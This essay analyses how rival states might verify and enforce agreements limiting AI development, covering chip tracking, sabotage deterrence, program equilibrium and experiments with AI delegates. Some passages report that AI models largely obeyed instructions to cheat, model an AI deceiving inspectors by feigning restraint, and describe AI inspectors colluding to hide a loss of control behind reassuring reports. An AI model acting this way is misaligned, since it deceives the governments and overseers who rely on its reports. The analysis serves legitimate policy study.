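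The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather nearly all AI chips into declared and monitored sites. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking chips now and keep data centres out of sensitive military bases, where no government would want inspectors.

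Hidden chips are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a site in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
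| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites, the exact size at which detection fails is uncertain. A state that tried to hide a site could make it harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

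How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals compared set a limit on the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. One sets it at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Assuming each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, we can estimate how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
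|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

If inspectors needed six months to find a hidden site, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would give them enough time even if the site had 100,000 chips. With a ceiling of 10²⁵, they would have enough time only if it had no more than about 1,000, and a site that small is hard to find at all.

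The higher ceiling won't stay adequate, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁶ after three years to rule out the same models. The 100,000 hidden chips could reach that in 36 days. Such an agreement therefore provides safety only for a limited time, unless it also restricts research into better methods or inspectors improve as quickly.

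Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what either would do about a violation. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which might be enough to exceed the ceiling once it is low.

Inspection carries risks that can make a government refuse it, as in 1946. Inspectors inside a data centre might steal the models, unless trusted AI systems could inspect in their place, and an enemy could use a list of every site to choose targets.

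### Threatening sabotage

If states can't agree on inspections, they might deter one another without them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, first with covert cyberattacks on model training and, if those fail, with attacks on data centres or their power supply. Each state would then expect its own bid to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation between major powers. They recommend that states build data centres away from cities and make clear what would provoke sabotage.

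The idea has an advantage in Fearon's terms. A trailing state doesn't have to believe that the leader will behave well after winning, since it can stop the leader from winning if it is willing to attack.

Suppose Belmar thinks that Arden's project has a probability *p* of producing a decisive lead, which would mean a loss of 10 for Belmar. Sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of starting a war, which would mean a loss of 15. Belmar expects to lose 10*p* if it does nothing and 5*p* + 3 if it sabotages the project, so it should choose sabotage only if *p* exceeds 60%. If the loss from war is 30 instead, Belmar expects to lose 5*p* + 6 from sabotage and should never choose it. Losses from a war between nuclear powers could easily be that large, and Arden would then have little reason to believe a threat of sabotage.

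In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether rivals could observe a dangerous project well enough to know when to sabotage it. This is a serious problem because sabotage must come before the project succeeds. In the Cold War, a government could wait until missiles were on their way before it retaliated. With AI, it would have to judge from outside whether a data centre was training an ordinary commercial model or one that could bring a decisive lead. It would start a needless conflict if it sabotaged an ordinary project, and let the rival win if it missed a dangerous one.

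Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are more sceptical still in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). One reason for doubt is that an attack on a data centre doesn't destroy the researchers' knowledge, their methods or any copies of the model stored elsewhere. It might delay Arden by a few months, which would matter much more if Belmar was a few months behind than if it was years behind.

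A secret sprint may not be worth the expense if Arden would probably lose its lead to sabotage. But the threat of sabotage also gives Arden reason to hide its data centres, bury them or spread them over many sites, which would make a later agreement harder to check.

The threat might work better as part of an agreement. A treaty could state which training runs are forbidden and let inspectors report on them. Both sides would then know what would provoke a response, and the response could come before the violator had benefited. But the inspectors would also give each side a list of the other's most valuable targets. Both sides would have to judge that the list made an attack less likely, by removing false alarms, rather than more likely to succeed.

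### One world or two holders

A deal between the United States and China could prevent either from dominating the other and still leave the rest of the world with little power. The terms of such an agreement matter more than how many states sign it.

Suppose the United States has 45 units of power, China has 25, and 30 other countries have 1 each. Under one deal, the United States and China stop adding to their power and let the others use AI up to the same ceiling. The others double their power, and their combined share rises from 30% to 46%. Under another deal, the United States and China agree to deny everyone else advanced chips and models but keep developing their own. If both double their power while the other countries gain none, the others' share falls to 18%.

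Under the first version, a third country could eventually pass the ceiling, so the signatories, like companies that agree to slow down, have both a safety reason and a selfish one to bind everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how the two can mix. It has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but it let five states keep weapons that the other members renounced. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all still have nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke of "two AI superpowers" keeping models from "non-state actors". That aim is much narrower, and most governments probably share it, but controls built for that purpose could later exclude weaker states too.

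China publicly argues for a wider arrangement. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes Xi's offers of open-source AI and technical help to developing countries. These offers could spread power or make the recipients dependent on China. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If the United States assembled a similar group, two blocs could form, each led by one supplier.

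Middle powers want a say as well. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree a pact on AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what it would contain, and it would need American and Chinese consent. But some middle powers have more than persuasion to offer. A system for tracking chips would depend on the Netherlands, where ASML is based, on South Korea, where two of the three memory makers are based, and on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Their governments could ask for seats on the inspecting body, or for access to AI below the ceiling, in return for their help. (Taiwan's position would be especially awkward, since Beijing claims the island.)

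An agreement to restrict computing could also concentrate power within each signatory. To comply, a government must know where the chips are, approve large training runs and be able to shut down data centres. A president could abuse these powers as easily as the power to license AI training. The other country's president might not object, because a partner who controls every data centre in their own country can more easily keep to the agreement.

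An agreement can also depend too much on the two people who made it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An assessor should look at who in each country could stop the leader from breaking or misusing the agreement. An American treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which makes it harder to conclude but gives people other than the president a stake in it. If inspectors reported to legislators as well as the two leaders, the leaders would find it harder to overlook each other's violations.

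## Whether AI would make agreement easier

AI could help rivals reach agreements by forecasting losses they would share, searching for terms they would all accept, watching for violations, and carrying out promises that its owners could not break. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects truthful AI and coordination tools to help a lot if people solve alignment.

AI forecasts could help when rivals disagree about a danger. If Alder fears a catastrophe and Birch doesn't, a forecast both companies trust could bring their estimates closer. But AI might also forecast who will win. In the earlier model of five contenders, a reliable forecast that one of them had a 60% chance of winning would make that contender refuse to share power.

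AI negotiators could also use secrets that people can't safely reveal to reach a deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI delegates could exchange secret information, settle on a deal, and then forget everything except its terms. In the earlier example, Arden expects 70 from a war because of its secret weapon. Belmar would actually get only 10 on average, so both would gain from any division of the disputed 100 that gave Arden between 70 and 90. Arden's delegate could show Belmar's delegate the weapon, and they could agree on 80 for Arden and 20 for Belmar. Belmar would never see the design, although it could guess from the terms that Arden was stronger than it had seemed.

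Unbreakable promises would help most where one side is growing stronger. Belmar had reason to attack early because a year later Arden would have no incentive to respect an equal division. If Arden's automated army followed the treaty and no Arden government could change its instructions, Belmar could safely wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes third-party "treaty bots" that enforce agreements between countries. But a government that can still overrule its army has not bound itself, and Davidson points out that strong commitments would require handing full military power to AI. The same technology would let a government commit irrevocably to retaliating even if doing so would hurt its own people. Such a commitment would be especially dangerous in a game of chicken.

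### How programs can cooperate

Software can make a promise depend on what the other side has promised. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who choose computer programs to act for them, where each program can read the other's code before acting. Suppose Alder and Birch play the earlier prisoner's dilemma only once, so neither can punish cheating later. Tennenholtz's program chooses restraint if the other program is identical to it, and races otherwise.

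| | Birch's program always restrains | Birch's program always races | Birch's program restrains only with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's program always restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Alder's program always races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alder's program restrains only with a copy of itself | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both companies submit the copy-matching program, each gets 3. Alder would get at most 1 by submitting anything else, because Birch's program would notice the difference and race. Mutual racing is still stable too, but among these three programs a company never does worse with the copy-matching one than with the one that always races. (The idea is older than its name. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to 1984.)

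Tennenholtz also proves more generally that programs like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their best to hurt it. Some of these outcomes are unfair, so the programs can enforce a bargain but don't determine how the gains are divided. For example, Birch's program might always restrain while Alder's restrains only half the time, for average payoffs of 4 to Alder and 1.5 to Birch. Birch would still lose by changing its program, since it would then get at most 1.

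Copy-matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one program would end the cooperation. Rival governments are unlikely to use identical AI. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that instead look for a proof about how the other program will behave. These programs can cooperate with programs unlike themselves, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

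One such program races unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will restrain. Two of these programs will both restrain if the permitted length is large enough, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs restrain. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and restrain, so the theorem's condition holds and the proof exists.

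These results concern short programs with exact rules. A frontier AI model contains a vast array of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove what it will do in every situation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which company made the other. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

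How much transparency is enough depends on what a cheat could win. Suppose Alder submits an AI system that pretends it will restrain but actually races, and Birch's inspection misses the deception with probability *f*. Alder expects

5*f* + 1(1 − *f*) = 1 + 4*f*,

which is more than the 3 from honest restraint if *f* exceeds 50%. If successful cheating would bring Alder 21 instead of 5, deception pays once *f* exceeds 10%. An inspection that is good enough for an ordinary commercial agreement could therefore be useless when cheating might bring a decisive lead.

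### The chicken-and-egg problem

While arguing against his own optimism, Davidson describes a "chicken and egg" problem that could keep rivals from inspecting each other's AI at all. With Arden and Belmar, it would go like this:

1. Arden won't rely on Belmar's AI until its own AI has examined the training data and code, where Belmar could have hidden something.
2. Belmar won't admit Arden's AI, because it might pass secrets back to Arden.
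3. Arden offers to prove that its AI will keep those secrets.
4. To check the proof, Belmar's AI would have to examine the training data and code of Arden's AI, and Arden refuses for the same reason that Belmar did.

In Davidson's story, this prevents the countries from training an AI system together. A joint system would avoid part of the problem, because both sides could watch its training from the beginning. But they would have to share methods to build it, and the leading country has the most to lose by sharing.

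A neutral country could build the inspector instead. Arden and Belmar would then have only one system to check, and its builder might have few secrets to protect. But the builder would need enough skill to make an inspector that better-funded rivals couldn't fool, and each side would have to believe that the other hadn't bribed the builder or hacked the inspector. If the inspector also enforced the treaty with weapons, its builder would become a military power.

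The two countries could also make the inspector forget what it has seen, but the country under inspection has to be able to confirm that it does. Confirming this may be easier than confirming that an AI system is trustworthy, because people can control the computer it runs on. Arden and Belmar could examine a computer together, run the inspector on it in a sealed room, allow it to answer only "yes" or "no", and destroy the computer afterwards. At one answer a month, a year of answers would contain at most 12 bits of information, far too little to describe a training method. A disloyal inspector could still use one answer to signal a valuable fact, such as that Belmar was close to a decisive lead.

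The rivals could also use a weaker inspector built entirely from published code. Each rival could study the inspector without exposing its own best methods, but the inspector might not understand the more advanced system it had to inspect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested a simple version of this skill by asking language models to read 239 short programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% after the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code. Today's models would probably do better. But a country trying to hide a violation would make its system much harder to read than these programs, and even a 12% error rate would be too high in the example where cheating brings 21.

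Governments can avoid this problem by limiting things that people can inspect, such as computing power, but they would then give up the main advantage of AI enforcement, which is that a rival could rely on a promise about future behaviour.

### Experiments with AI delegates

Any help AI gives in reaching agreement would not matter if people became less cooperative when they let it act for them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, finds that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. The experiments suggest that the effect depends largely on what people can tell the AI to do for them and whether they can later change their minds.

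In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four. Each person received 40 tokens, and each group had ten rounds to pay 80 tokens into a common account. If a group fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some people chose every payment themselves, while others programmed an agent beforehand and could not adjust it during the game.

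People with agents paid in more rounds, but their groups did not do better overall. When members could pay only 0, 2 or 4 tokens a round, groups with agents paid more in total but did not reach the target significantly more often. When members could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, and groups with agents did so significantly less often. Groups with agents also shared the burden less equally.

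An earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found more encouraging results. Terrucha and colleagues note that groups in that experiment faced a 90% risk of loss, which made reaching the target clearly worthwhile. At a 50% risk, a person who paid a fair share of 20 kept 20, which is also what a person in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep on average. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that agents help by preventing people from reacting emotionally to one another's moves. However, this rigidity also prevents groups from making up a small shortfall in the last round. Most participants in the earlier experiment said they would rather play the game themselves than delegate to an agent.

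Delegation had a much clearer effect on honesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers.

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| They gave a machine exact rules | About 75% |
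| They chose example data to train a machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could leave the details to the machine. A president who tells an AI negotiator to "get the best terms" could similarly benefit from deception without ordering it.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't request significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. The machines overwhelmingly obeyed, but about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' obedience but usually did not end it. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current ones may refuse more often. The effect of vague instructions depends on how people behave,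 so newer models might not remove it.

People may be least willing to delegate decisions to AI when they most want to cooperate. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants let a language model make just over half of their decisions about whether to trust someone, but only about a quarter of their decisions in a stag hunt, which is an assurance game. They probably delegated less in the stag hunt because they wanted to cooperate and feared the model might not. Leaders who believed they were in an assurance game might be reluctant to leave the decision to AI for the same reason.

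AI may be more useful for finding terms. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person knew only how much the chips were worth to them. In each game, they could use an adviser that proposed moves, a coach that commented on their own moves, or a delegate that acted for them. Groups with access to delegates achieved about 62% of the largest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier study. Advisers and coaches made almost no difference, because people often changed or ignored good suggestions.

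The evidence for the delegates' advantage is weak. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10), and the comparison groups came from a different experiment. The adviser and the coach also used up part of each one-minute turn, leaving people little time to think. When asked which they would choose again, 44% of participants said the adviser and 19% the delegate. A mediator that suggests excellent terms may therefore achieve little if leaders insist on revising them, although leaders might have good reasons for doing so that a trading game leaves out.

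AI agents don't reliably cooperate with each other either, even when being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one language model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read each other's code over ten rounds of competition. They told some copies to cooperate honestly, some to deceive and some to maximise their score. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then simulated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either honest or deceptive programs could take over, depending on which were common at the start. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the score-maximisers always took over.

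War games have produced more worrying results. In one of the best-known, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models direct simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are too old to show how current ones would behave.

These findings are better evidence of how people instruct and judge AI than of whether rival leaders could rely on it. The participants risked only small sums, while leaders could lose office or a war. The experimenters also guaranteed that nobody would secretly replace an agent or rewrite its program halfway through. Rival governments would have to create that guarantee themselves, which brings back the problem of mutual inspection.

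### Who else could use these tools

Anything that helps rivals coordinate could also help conspirators. Hadshar made this point to Qureshi about AI tools that could help people planning a coup. Suppose ten generals would each join a coup if at least six others did, but none dares to speak first. A program could collect their pledges in secret and reveal them only when it had seven. The same program could help ten generals resist a president who had ordered them to break the law.

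Hadshar thinks such tools might make the majority more powerful than it has ever been, because large numbers of people could act together quickly. Large groups may have more to gain from the tools than small ones, since a few conspirators can already coordinate in person. But the majority would benefit only if ordinary people had access to the tools and the ruler didn't run them, because a president who controlled the pledge program would have a list of everyone who had pledged to resist.

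AI systems could also cooperate against their owners. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion, in which AI agents that should check one another stay silent. They cite reports that some agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Suppose Arden and Belmar each place an AI inspector in the other's data centres. If the inspectors can read each other well enough to cooperate, they might both hide the same loss of control and send each government a reassuring report. Openness between AI systems is therefore safer when people, or AI systems that can't communicate with the inspectors, check a sample of the results.

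Agreements that nobody can break also carry a danger. Hadshar fears that a few powers could use AI to permanently enforce a division of the world's resources, though she is unsure whether this will be technically possible. She notes that rival states conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A permanent bargain could remove such pressure from rivals even if several powers remained, because none would be free to challenge how another ruled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that such an agreement could last even after all its parties regretted it.

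Even a small reduction in the chance that an agreement ends makes a large difference over time. If a division of power has a 10% chance of collapsing in each decade, it has a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI enforcement reduces the chance of collapse to 1% per decade, the division has a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

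An expiry date would keep the agreement from being permanent but weaken the promise. If Arden's army has to respect the equal division for only five years, Belmar may attack in the fourth. The rivals could reduce this problem by letting AI enforce only narrow limits, such as a ban on certain training runs, and leaving territory and wealth to ordinary politics. They could also let either side withdraw after two years' notice, which would give the other time to prepare. Belmar would then be safe only if two years were enough to make up for Arden's greater strength.
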